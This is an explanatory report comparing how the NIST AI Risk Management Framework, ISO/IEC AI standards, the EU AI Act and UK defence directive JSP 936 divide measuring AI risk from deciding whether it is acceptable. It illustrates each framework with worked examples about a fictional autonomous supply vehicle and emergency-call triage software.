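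NIST returns to the quality of metrics several times, which matters because a metric can stay the same while the danger increases. Suppose the vehicle's miss rate stays at 2% all year while farmers report a growing number of narrow escapes. The detector may be working as well as before, and the extra danger may come from other drivers forcing people through the fence. Or the test images may no longer resemble the track. In both cases the army needs another metric, such as the number of times the vehicle passes within two metres of someone. The army would notice the discrepancy by comparing feedback from users and communities with internal measures of performance, as the Playbook suggests.

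### What Manage covers

Under Manage 1.1, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook chapter on this function, describes this as formally weighing the system's risks against its benefits, and notes that AI may not be the right solution. Under Manage 2.1, the organisation also considers non-AI alternatives. The army could instead send a truck with a driver, who might be better at noticing farmers but would be exposed to attack, and a test score for the detector would not settle that choice.

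The NIST framework is vague about who makes the decision. Manage 1.1 begins "A determination is made" without specifying by whom, and Govern 2.3 gives responsibility for risk decisions to the organisation's executive leadership. Under the military standard, by contrast, the level of risk determines how senior the official who accepts it must be. NIST's wording has to suit a ten-person company as well as an army, so it could hardly specify ranks. But an organisation that adopts the framework has to specify for itself who can accept a risk, or it may find after an accident that several people each thought someone else had accepted it.

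Organisations then rank their risks by impact, likelihood, and the resources or methods available to treat them. The Playbook gives priority to risks involving physical safety, legal liability, regulatory compliance, and negative impacts on individuals, groups or society, which covers most risks of concern. The main framework is more specific. It calls for the most urgent priority and the most thorough process for safety risks that could cause serious injury or death, and for the risks the organisation judges to be highest in a given context of use.

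There are four possible responses to a risk. For the smoke, the army could:

- mitigate the risk by making the vehicle stop when visibility drops
- avoid it by keeping the vehicle off the track during the burning season
- transfer it through insurance or a contract with the manufacturer
- accept it and drive on.

NIST does not rank these responses, whereas the Department of Defense ranks design changes above warnings and training. The lack of a ranking matters most for transferring risk, because insurance would protect the army's budget without making a farmer on the track any less likely to be hit.

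NIST defines residual risk in two ways. Its chapter on framing risk uses the international definition, the risk left after treatment. Manage 1.4, under which organisations document negative residual risk for buyers and users, defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". The two definitions could give different answers for the supply vehicle. The fence reduces expected deaths from 0.04 to 0.0008. That 0.0008 is clearly residual under the international definition, but a manufacturer using the other one might leave it out because the fence has mitigated the risk. The Playbook doesn't resolve this, since it describes residual risks as those the organisation has accepted, transferred or only minimally mitigated. An army buying the vehicle would do better to ask for the risk left after treatment.

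Manage also covers switching a system off. The Playbook lists five situations in which this may be necessary:

- The system has reached the end of its life.
- Its risks exceed the organisation's tolerance.
- The organisation lacks the capacity to mitigate them adequately.
- The feasible mitigations would not meet legal or other standards.
- Monitoring has revealed an impending risk that nobody can mitigate in time.

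Switching the system off can also cause harm, because the camp still needs water. The Playbook therefore recommends planning for backups, which for the army might be two trucks and some trained drivers. It also recommends setting deactivation thresholds in advance, keeping evidence for investigators, and deciding what an updated system must achieve before it returns to service.

The NIST framework gives the people at risk a larger role than the 2012 military procedure, which gave the farmers no representative. NIST asks organisations to consult affected communities when assessing a system, if the organisation's risk tolerance makes this necessary, and to tell those communities about incidents and errors. It does not give them a vote on whether to deploy the system.

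### Measure 2.6

The division between measuring and managing is less clear for safety. Under Measure 2.6, an organisation regularly evaluates the system for the safety risks it identified under Map. Before deployment, the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe, that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance", and that it can fail safely, particularly outside the conditions it can handle. The safety metrics should reflect reliability and robustness, real-time monitoring, and response times when the system fails.

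NIST puts the comparison of remaining risk with risk tolerance in the Measure function, although this comparison is close to a decision about whether the risk is acceptable. None of the 13 subcategories of the Manage function mentions risk tolerance. The Playbook's chapter on Manage often mentions it, and the Playbook's advice on Measure 2.6 refers readers to that chapter for details on managing safety risks. But a reader who used only the framework's main text would find the test for acceptable safety risk under Measure.

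A sensible argument for this arrangement is that testers may check a result against a limit more honestly than a manager who wants to deploy. The check takes little judgement once the organisation has set the limit. Separating the check from the decision to proceed also makes it obvious when a manager goes ahead despite a failed check.

Comparing the risk with the limit still takes judgement. Suppose that stopping in low visibility works perfectly, so the best estimate of the risk on the fenced track falls back to 0.0008 expected deaths, which is under the limit of 0.001. At the pessimistic miss rate of 5%, the figure is 0.002, or twice the limit. Whether the vehicle passes depends on which estimate the testers use. NIST recommends reporting measures of uncertainty, but 2.6 includes no rule for choosing between the two estimates. If the testers choose one without saying so, they have in effect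 decided on the commander's behalf what risk is acceptable.

The metrics NIST names in 2.6 do not produce a figure to compare with the limit, either. The Playbook suggests stress tests, deliberately introduced faults, tests that recreate past accidents, and records of injuries and response times. It then suggests comparing this information with the organisation's tolerances. These tests are useful, but the army itself would still have to calculate expected deaths by combining their results with the number of encounters from Map.

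The order of work can also cause problems. Treatment belongs to Manage, so an organisation cannot complete Measure 2.6 in a single pass from Map to Manage. In the smoke example, the army had to measure the risk, change the vehicle and measure again. NIST allows for this by making the process iterative. An organisation that treats the functions as four consecutive stages could easily test the original vehicle, approve a mitigation and never check whether it worked.

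The NIST framework separates measuring risks from managing them, but handles safety alongside the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. A safety risk goes through the same four functions as a privacy risk, but has to pass a stricter test. An organisation that needs a hazard log, a fixed order of mitigations or a named authority for accepting risk has to get them elsewhere.

### Who sets the limit?

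The organisation has to set the limit of 0.001 before anyone can apply Measure 2.6. Leaders can set overall policy on risk tolerance under Govern, and the organisation determines and documents its tolerances under Map 1.5. NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook chapter on policies and responsibilities, describes a typical scoring method, in which an organisation multiplies impact by likelihood and places the result on a scale such as red, amber and green. The organisation chooses where amber ends and red begins, so two armies could both follow the framework and give the same vehicle different ratings.

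Laws and industry rules can narrow the choice of risk tolerance. NIST tells organisations to follow them where they exist and to define a "reasonable" tolerance where they do not. It concedes that where people have not worked out how to specify tolerance for AI, a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable. An army can draw on decades of practice with vehicle accidents, but a company releasing a general-purpose chatbot has no comparable history to help it decide how much bad medical advice is tolerable.

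NIST comes closest to setting its own limit in its description of unacceptable risk. If significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, it says development and deployment should cease safely until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. But the framework gives no numerical threshold for "catastrophic", and it is voluntary.

The Playbook also advises organisations to review their tolerances regularly and recalibrate them as needed using information from monitoring. This is reasonable if, for instance, a new village is built beside the track, but less so if the army measures 0.002, raises its limit to 0.003 and declares the vehicle safe. A dated record of the limit, written under Map 1.5 before the tests, would at least show that it had been changed.

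### Risks that nobody can measure

Some risks have no usable metric. Farmers might come to trust the vehicle so much that they stop looking up when they hear it, and the army could not measure that habit before it developed. Under Measure 1.1, the army would document that it had not measured this risk, and the Playbook suggests also explaining why. Under Measure 3.2, the army would consider other ways to track the risk. The Playbook's suggestions include research with users, regular contact with affected communities, ways for people to challenge faulty outputs, and rewards for outsiders who find problems.

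The Playbook also suggests recording how often these risks occur and how severe they are, including to inform decisions about whether to go ahead with the next version. This is difficult because the risks are by definition hard to measure, though a rough count of incidents might be possible once the vehicle is in use.

NIST does not say how an unmeasured risk affects the result of 2.6. On a strict reading, the army has not demonstrated that this part of the risk is within tolerance, so the vehicle fails. On a looser reading, the army has documented the gap as 1.1 recommends and can carry on. The US military standard avoids this ambiguity for unfinished software safety work by assigning a default risk level. The strict reading seems better for risks that could kill somebody, since otherwise an organisation could remove a risk from its safety assessment by not finding a way to measure it.

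NIST reports no consensus on robust, verifiable ways to measure AI risk and trustworthiness, and warns that people can oversimplify metrics or game them. Laboratory results may differ from the risks that emerge in use, and measurements early in a system's life may differ from later ones. A model's inner workings may be too opaque for anyone to interpret a measurement with confidence. The company that builds a system may not disclose its risk metrics, or may use different ones from the organisation that runs it. The supply vehicle's manufacturer, for example, counts misses per person shown to the camera, while the army cares about deaths per vehicle.

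NIST adds that systems meant to replace human work need a human baseline, which is hard to establish because people and AI do the same job differently. A human driver on the track might miss fewer people in smoke but more at the end of a long shift. The army would want to know both before judging whether 0.0008 was good or bad. In the Playbook, NIST also calls performance estimates insufficient, because tests on datasets can only predict what might cause harm. It asks for more direct evidence of who a deployed system affects and how.

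### The revision

NIST is revising version 1.0 and plans to update the Playbook afterwards. It had apparently not published a draft of either by early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains current and there are no proposed changes to Measure or Manage to examine.

The *2025 AI Action Plan*, a US government policy document, recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework. This would most clearly affect Govern 3, which deals with diversity in the teams that make risk decisions, and the mention of demographic diversity in Map 1.2. Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, might also change, although it does not mention climate change by name. The recommendation does not mention risk tolerance or the test in Measure 2.6, though NIST may revise more than the plan suggested.

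The framework's name could also change. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that a September executive order directed US agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence", and that some agencies still use the old term. By the end of September, NIST had renamed its AI topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its original name.

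NIST has been adding documents around the framework. In July 2024 it published a profile for generative AI, which adapts the framework to that technology. In April 2026 it released a concept note for another profile, to guide operators of critical infrastructure. The newest addition is a draft on measurement, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, published in August 2026. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes the draft as a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives. Comments closed on 6 October. The draft is separate from the risk framework, and an organisation that used it to design better tests would still have to set its own risk tolerance.

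## How do ISO standards and the EU AI Act divide the two tasks?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). These standards are voluntary, like NIST's framework, but an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets one of them. The EU AI Act is a law that will require companies to manage the risks of certain AI systems and, in a separate article, to make those systems appropriately accurate.

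### Four ISO documents

| Document | What it covers | Can an organisation get certified against it? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Guidance on managing any kind of risk | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on managing AI risk | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for an AI management system | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people and society | No |

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. By that definition, a late water delivery and a farmer's death are both risks to the army running our fictional supply vehicle. The death counts because the army presumably aims not to kill farmers. An organisation that left bystanders out of its objectives could follow the whole process carefully and still overlook them. That is harder to do under the US military standard, because its definition of a hazard starts from death and injury.

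ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, follows the structure of ISO 31000. It keeps that standard's principles, its advice on building risk management into an organisation, and its process for identifying, analysing, evaluating, treating and monitoring risks, and it adds guidance on AI to each. Its annexes list common objectives and sources of risk, such as a complex environment or a high level of automation, and relate the process to the stages of an AI system's life. An analyst might count smoke as part of a complex environment, but the standard contains no test for smoke and no limit on expected deaths.

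### Assessment and measurement in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and records an organisation uses to run its AI work. The standard puts measurement and risk assessment in separate clauses. NIST lists most of these clauses in its comparison of the standard with its own framework.

| Task | Clauses | What the vehicle's manufacturer might do |
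|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6.1.2 and 8.2 | Choose a method for rating risks, then rate the risk of a collision |
| Risk treatment | 6.1.3 and 8.3 | Decide on a backup brake, fit it and check that it works |
| Impact assessment | 6.1.4 and 8.4 | Consider how constant filming affects farmers |
| Monitoring and measurement | 9.1 | Decide what to measure and how often, and evaluate the results |

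The first three tasks each have two clauses because the organisation plans them under clause 6 and carries them out under clause 8. According to *ISO 42001 Requirements*, a guide from the compliance company Advisera, organisations must repeat the risk and impact assessments regularly, particularly after major changes, and keep records of them. Retraining the detector would be a good reason to repeat both assessments.

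ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, distinguishes the two assessments by who could suffer. Risk assessment concerns the organisation, while impact assessment concerns individuals, groups and society. It calls confusing them one of the most common mistakes in applying the standard. But the two overlap, and a farmer's death belongs in both. Under the standard, organisations should also consider consequences for individuals and societies when they assess risk, and take account of the impact assessment's findings.

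Clause 9.1 may be less about the detector than its title suggests. Advisera describes clause 9 as covering the performance of AI systems, but the catalogue summary in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) describes it as focused on the performance of the management system. Both readings are possible because the organisation decides what it needs to measure. The manufacturer could track how many risk reviews its staff finished on time and leave out the miss rate. Tests of the detector fit more naturally under a control for verification and validation in Annex A, the standard's list of reference controls, but an organisation can leave out a control if it justifies doing so.

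If monitoring showed the miss rate rising from 2% to 4%, somebody would have to return to the risk assessment and work out what the increase meant for people on the track. ISO/IEC 42001 places the comparison between safety risk and tolerance in risk assessment, several clauses away from the measurements, whereas NIST includes it in its Measure function.

### What goes into an impact assessment

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment but describes it only briefly. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, explains how to do one. Because it is guidance, it recommends steps and does not strictly require any. It advises an organisation to settle when it will assess a system, who will do the work, who will approve the result, and which uses are sensitive enough to need closer review. The assessment should then document:

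- the system, its intended uses, its data and its models
- where the organisation will use it, and whom it could affect
- the benefits and harms that people could reasonably foresee
- what could happen if the system fails or somebody misuses it
- what the organisation will do about the harms.

For the supply vehicle, this would include soldiers who no longer have to drive through an ambush and farmers who take a longer route to avoid the camera. A military hazard log would probably omit both. Under the guidance, the organisation sets its own scale for how serious an impact is, so the army would decide how to weigh the soldiers' benefit against the farmers' detour.

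### What an auditor can certify

According to Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained*, auditors check clauses 4 to 10, which cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. The certificate therefore applies to the management system. Schellman's *How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) describes how StackAware carried out its own risk assessment, impact assessment and risk treatment, then hired Schellman to certify the management system as a whole.

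An auditor would ask the vehicle's manufacturer for its method for rating risks, the completed assessment, and evidence that staff had carried out the planned treatments. The auditor should notice if the company had never assessed the risk of a collision, but would not drive the vehicle through smoke, recalculate the 0.0008 expected deaths or decide whether that figure was acceptable. The manufacturer could therefore hold a valid certificate and still sell a dangerous vehicle, if it followed its procedures and they led to the wrong answer. For this reason, the international rules for certification bodies forbid companies from putting a management-system mark on a product or its packaging.

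The certificate still has some value to a buyer. Unlike a single test report, it gives the army a reason to believe that somebody will repeat the assessment when the detector changes.

### Article 9 and Article 15

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and ranking emergency calls, and AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. General-purpose models have a separate chapter and their own code of practice. Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The organisation that uses the system is called the deployer.

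In the European Commission's current text of the EU AI Act, *Article 9* covers risk management and *Article 15* sets out the duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

| | Article 9 | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Uses the provider must consider | The intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse | Not specified, though the system must cope with errors and attacks |
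| Level to reach | An acceptable residual risk | An "appropriate" level |
| What the deployer receives | Information about the system and, where appropriate, training | The accuracy figures and the metrics behind them |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy. It directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness and cybersecurity provisions.

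Article 9 describes a cycle in which the provider identifies, estimates and evaluates risks, takes measures against them, and repeats the process when monitoring after release reveals something new. The measures follow an order similar to the one in the US military standard. Providers first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. They then control the risks they could not eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

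Under Article 9, providers must test a high-risk system before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. For software that ranks emergency calls, a threshold might be recognising at least 95% of life-threatening calls, with a stated level of confidence. The tests must also show that the system meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. One set of trials can therefore support both the declared accuracy and the risk assessment.

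Even after a system passes the threshold, Article 9 requires that the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk be acceptable, since many small risks can add up to a large one. The threshold has to suit the system's *intended purpose*, but the risk assessment also has to cover misuse, so a provider could pass every planned test and learn nothing about what happens when people use the system in another way.

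The Act does not specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from two European standards organisations, gives that task to the provider, the company that wants to sell the system. Regulators can challenge the provider's judgement later. In the US military procedure, a government official makes the judgement.

### An accurate system that fails Article 9

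A fictional company sells software that ranks emergency calls by urgency. The company declares in the instructions that the software puts 96% of life-threatening calls in the top group, and independent tests confirm the figure. If 96% is an appropriate level for this use, the company has met the accuracy requirement in Article 15.

The software's intended purpose is to rank calls. An ambulance goes to everyone in the top group, and a nurse rings back everyone else within ten minutes. The nurses recognise 95% of the emergencies that the software ranked too low. On busy nights, however, staff in some control rooms close low-ranked calls without ringing back, a practice the company never considered.

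Take a control room that receives 1,000 life-threatening calls a year. The software misses 40 of them. If the nurses ring everyone back, they fail to recognise 5% of those 40:

Emergencies without help = 40 × 0.05 = 2

If staff instead close a fifth of the low-ranked calls, and nurses ring back the rest:

Emergencies without help = 40 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 9.6

Almost five times as many people go without help, even though the software is as accurate as before. To bring the figure back to two by improving the software alone, the company would have to raise the software's accuracy from 96% to more than 99%.

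The company could have foreseen the misuse. The draft European standard uses the Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that can result from foreseeable human behaviour. It adds that the misuse can be intentional or unintentional. Tired staff with a long queue and a list of calls marked as less urgent will predictably neglect the bottom of the list, and the company could have learned this by visiting a control room.

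It therefore fails Article 9, because it did not estimate and evaluate a risk from foreseeable misuse. Its judgement of the overall residual risk is also unsound, because it accepted about two unaided emergencies a year when the true number could be close to ten. Declaring the accuracy figure more prominently would not correct either failure.

Article 9 seems to require measures against misuse, because it tells providers to eliminate or reduce risks "identified and evaluated" under the whole of its second paragraph. The company might point out that the article also requires measures against the risks identified under point (a) of that paragraph, which mentions only the intended purpose, while misuse appears in point (b). Given the wording about the whole paragraph, this argument looks weak. The rule that limits Article 9 to risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably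 reduce wouldn't help the company either. The software could keep a call open until a nurse had recorded ringing back, and because that design is feasible, a warning in the manual would probably not be enough.

Article 9 also requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. The declared 96% is an average, so if the test recordings contained few children, the software could miss far more of their calls without lowering the figure much.

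For most systems listed in Annex III, including this one, the provider checks its own compliance before release. For AI in products such as medical devices, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, adds the Act's requirements to the product's existing conformity assessment. That assessment covers both the AI system and the provider's quality management system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers only a management system.

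### Military systems and machinery

None of this applies to the army's supply vehicle. The European Commission describes AI systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes as exempt, whoever carries out the activity. The legal wording, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, instead excludes systems where, and in so far as, someone markets, puts into service or uses them exclusively for those purposes, so the vehicle's use matters as well as the purpose it was designed for. If the army lent the vehicle to a town to deliver water after a flood, the exclusion might no longer apply.

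Recital 24 of the Act justifies the exclusion by citing the EU treaties and public international law, which also governs defence. The exclusion's limits are less certain for national security. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, warns that national security may be hard to distinguish from public security in practice.

If the manufacturer also sold a civilian version for carrying tools around building sites, the Act's military exclusion would not cover it. But the vehicle would probably count as machinery, and the Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the direct scope of Articles 9 and 15. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Act's requirements will also be taken into account in aviation rules, through aviation law's own procedures.

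For other products, the Omnibus requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already protects people at least as well as Articles 9 to 15, so that it can limit the duplicated duties. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining Article 9 with the risk management that other EU laws require. Under another change, a system that meets certain conditions in the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products will count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, but its provider will still have to assess the risks under Article 9.

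### The postponed dates

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were late.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking emergency calls | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

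A system put on the market before the duties apply to it is exempt from most of them until its provider significantly changes the design. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, so a company could put its first unit on sale in November 2027 and go on selling identical ones without meeting Article 9. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so if the fictional emergency-call company sold to public control rooms, it could not leave the misuse unassessed indefinitely.

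### The missing risk management standard

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. The standard for risk management, prEN 18228, is still a draft.

The drafting committee finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). National standards bodies then collected comments, in Finland from 10 May to 9 July 2026 (SFS, *prEN 18228*, 2026) and in Germany from 11 September to 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). A separate draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, also went out for comment in May.

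The first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, EN 18286, covers quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced its listing in the Official Journal on 19 October. Companies can therefore follow a harmonised standard for running their organisation, but not for deciding whether a particular system is too dangerous. European standards bodies have also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but an adopted standard creates no presumption of compliance unless it is listed in the Official Journal.

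The gap matters most for manufacturers that want to avoid an outside assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. For high-risk AI, they can use that option only if harmonised standards or Commission specifications cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how these standards are written.

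CEN-CENELEC's draft bases its definition of risk on product safety rather than on ISO 31000, which an annex discusses separately. The definition combines the probability of harm with its severity and excludes risks that organisations themselves face. Testing has its own clause within the risk management process, between evaluating risks and controlling them. According to a note on trials in real-world conditions, the conformity check includes whether the overall residual risk is acceptable under both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The emergency-call company would have had to consider the closed calls during that check.

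The draft also requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but, like NIST's framework, it leaves the acceptable level to them.

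## How does UK defence assess ethical risk and safety risk?

The UK Ministry of Defence requires two assessments of the same AI system. A project team rates the system's ethical risk, and the rating determines who has to approve the project. Engineers also look for hazards that the AI introduces and pass them to the ministry's existing safety processes for equipment. Both requirements come from the ministry's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936 Part 1.

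The latest version of JSP 936 appears to be 1.1, from November 2024. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so a new version may come soon. *AI in defence*, a 2026 article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, still treats JSP 936 as the main framework for responsible military AI in the UK.

Part 2 is a toolkit for ethical risk assessment that the ministry does not appear to have published. *Supporting Resources*, a page on a training site built with the ministry's science laboratory, tells readers to ask their contacts in defence for a copy. Other pages on the site describe some of the toolkit's contents.

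### The five principles

The ministry adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2022. JSP 936 turns each one into work for the project team.

| Principle | What the team must do | For the supply vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Identify everyone the system affects, including civilians and targets of military action, and assess the effects on each group | Compare the danger to farmers with the danger to soldiers who would otherwise drive |
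| Responsibility | State who is accountable and where people exercise control, for each agreed use | Name who answers for a collision on this track, and check again before using another |
| Understanding | Work out what each group needs to know to deal with the system responsibly | Teach the soldier at the depot when the detector tends to fail |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Analyse data, learning algorithms and models for unwanted bias, and plan how to monitor and reduce harm | Check whether the training images include people in local dress |
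| Reliability | Show that the system works, copes with unexpected inputs and resists attack | Test the detector and brakes in dust and smoke |

The ministry expects teams to balance the principles against each other, and says that a good result will look different for each use. It does not ask them to score each principle.

The evidence for one principle often supports another. The ministry accepts that a particular decision by a learned system may be impossible to explain in terms people can follow. It argues that performance is what matters, so testing is critically important. The soldier at the depot may never learn why the detector missed one farmer, but testers could tell him that it misses people more often when they are crouching. This is useful, but it won't help him predict what the detector will do in untested situations.

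### How much testing is enough?

The central rule for reliability requires teams to define performance targets for the operating context and show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. The amount of testing therefore depends on what would happen if the system failed.

Suppose the target for the supply vehicle's detector is a miss rate below 5%, and the detector had four misses in 200 trials, as described earlier. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of four or fewer misses would be about 2.6%, so the result meets the target at 95% confidence but not at 99%. If the army wanted the detector to sort old patrol photographs, a missed person might waste ten minutes of an analyst's time, and 95% confidence would probably be enough. For a vehicle driving among farmers, the army could reasonably require 99%, and the manufacturer would need more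 trials, such as 300 with no more than six misses.

The ministry doesn't provide a table for converting risk into confidence, and it declines to set a scale of dependability. It leaves risk owners to judge whether the evidence is adequate. Somebody therefore has to estimate the risk before testers can know how many trials they need.

Teams must also test across the whole operational design domain, including its boundaries and realistic unusual cases, and must show that the system behaves safely outside it. For machine learning, they must keep three separate datasets: one to train the model, one for developers to check its progress, and one for a separate team to verify the result. If the army buys a civilian system, it must identify how military use differs from the conditions the system was designed for. For example, someone on a track near a forward camp might try to fool the detector with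 patterned cloth, which is unlikely on a building site.

When AI replaces an existing method, the team must consider whether the old performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be enough to show that the AI does at least as well overall, a principle called Globally At Least Equivalent. For the supply vehicle, the team would compare the AI with a soldier driving a truck.

These rules are harder to apply to AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps, use software tools and remember earlier work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, such as that a system will behave repeatably and that old evidence stays valid. All eight are less reliable for agents. An agent that planned the vehicle's deliveries could change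 its behaviour as its memory filled up, without anyone installing an update. JSP 936 requires new tests when a team updates an AI system, so this change might not trigger them. The army would then have to rely on the separate duty to monitor performance in use. Richard and colleagues suggest giving test evidence an expiry date and making a named person responsible for whatever remains uncertain.

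### Rating the ethical risk

A team must assess a project's ethical risk at the start, and again whenever a material change in scope or outputs suggests that the risk has changed. The assessment must cover the five principles and the possible harms.

The unpublished toolkit starts with five questions, according to *The UK's AI Principles*, another page on the training site:

1. What are you trying to achieve?
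2. Why are you using AI?
3. Who might it affect, and how?
4. Where will people use it?
5. How might it fail, and what would happen then?

The last question also covers misuse and the consequences of not using the system. The same page advises teams to consider the ethical risks of the activity itself before they add AI to it. For the supply vehicle, the team would first consider that soldiers already drive trucks down the track, where some may die in ambushes and a tired driver can hit a farmer. It would then ask what changes when software does the driving. The page also warns against skipping the assessment to save time, saying that "doing something stupid faster than your opponent is not a strategic advantage." Teams can consult a library of earlier projects, which helps when a capability is urgent. The toolkit also contains a method for identifying who has a stake in the system, and a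 page of questions for each principle.

The team then gives the system one of five overall ratings based on the risk's impact and likelihood, much as the US military's matrix combines severity and probability. The rating determines the level of approval.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical | The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or ministers by exception |
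| Severe | The same as Critical |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Moderate | The part of defence running the project, such as the Army, which may delegate to its normal business processes |
| Minor | The same as Moderate |

The directive's table appears to group Critical with Severe and Moderate with Minor, so there are five ratings but only three levels of approval. The training site lists four ratings, omitting Severe, but this wouldn't change who gives approval if the table does group them this way. Part 1 has no impact scale or likelihood bands, so an outsider can't work out from it what would make the supply vehicle Severe rather than Major. The training site refers teams to JSP 892, the ministry's risk management policy, for the risk calculation.

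JSP 892 has its own thresholds for reporting and approval, based on factors such as financial risk. A project with a high ethical risk rating goes to more senior decision-makers even if it falls below those thresholds, so a cheap project can reach ministers. If the ethical risk is high enough, teams must also refer novel or contentious uses of AI, and AI in systems that apply physical force, to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which sets the ministry's AI policy.

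If severe harms are already occurring, for example, the ministry's directive also requires the team to halt development or deployment safely until it can manage the risks. This requirement matches NIST's description of unacceptable risk almost word for word, but NIST's framework is voluntary, whereas the directive is an order to the ministry's staff.

### Why residual risk?

The level of approval depends on residual risk, which the ministry defines as the severity of a risk if the controls are in place and working as intended. Two other available figures are inherent risk, which is the risk before any controls, and target risk, which is the level an organisation aims for.

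The ministry doesn't explain its choice, but the alternatives would work badly. A self-driving two-tonne vehicle has a very high inherent risk before safeguards such as brakes are counted, so using inherent risk would send a large share of ordinary projects to the top of the ministry for approval. Using target risk would let a team get an easier approval by setting a lower target.

Residual risk ratings also have a weakness, because they assume that mitigations are "working as intended". Suppose the team rates the supply vehicle Moderate at the start of the project, on the assumption that the backup brake will catch nearly all of the detector's misses. The Army approves the project itself. A year later, tests in smoke show that the brake fails in half of those misses. With that failure rate, the project might have been rated Severe, and the Second Permanent Under-Secretary would have had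 to decide whether to approve it. The team has to manage risk throughout the system's life and reassess it as necessary, so it should seek a new approval. But the project's scope and outputs have not changed, so a team under pressure could argue that nothing had triggered a fresh assessment.

### The safety route

The safety assessment starts with a hazard analysis, in which the team must identify the hazards that the AI introduces. For machine learning, these include failures in the data. The team must then report any new hazards to the safety process for the whole system, which sets extra requirements to deal with them.

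For example, suppose the detector's developers notice that few of their training images show people carrying straw. At harvest time, the detector could miss a farmer whose outline is hidden under a bundle. The developers can collect more images, but they don't control the vehicle's speed or brakes, so they report the hazard to the engineers responsible for the vehicle. Those engineers could require it to drive at walking pace during the harvest.

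The ministry then relies on older documents for most of the detail.

| Document | Its role for AI |
|---|---|
| JSP 815 | Sets goals and guidance for safety management systems, which depend on evidence |
| JSP 375 and JSP 376 | Cover health and safety, and safety when buying equipment; analysts must include risks peculiar to AI in the wider safety cases and risk assessments |
| Defence Standard 00-056 | Sets safety management requirements for whole systems |
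| Defence Standard 00-055 | Sets safety requirements for software and other programmable parts |

Teams must show that they comply with the two defence standards "where appropriate". JSP 936 cites the 2021 edition of 00-055, which covers conventional software and machine learning but no other kinds of AI. That edition covers the supply vehicle's detector. A route planner that reasoned from hand-written rules would also count as AI under JSP 936, but its developers might have to work out additional safety measures themselves.

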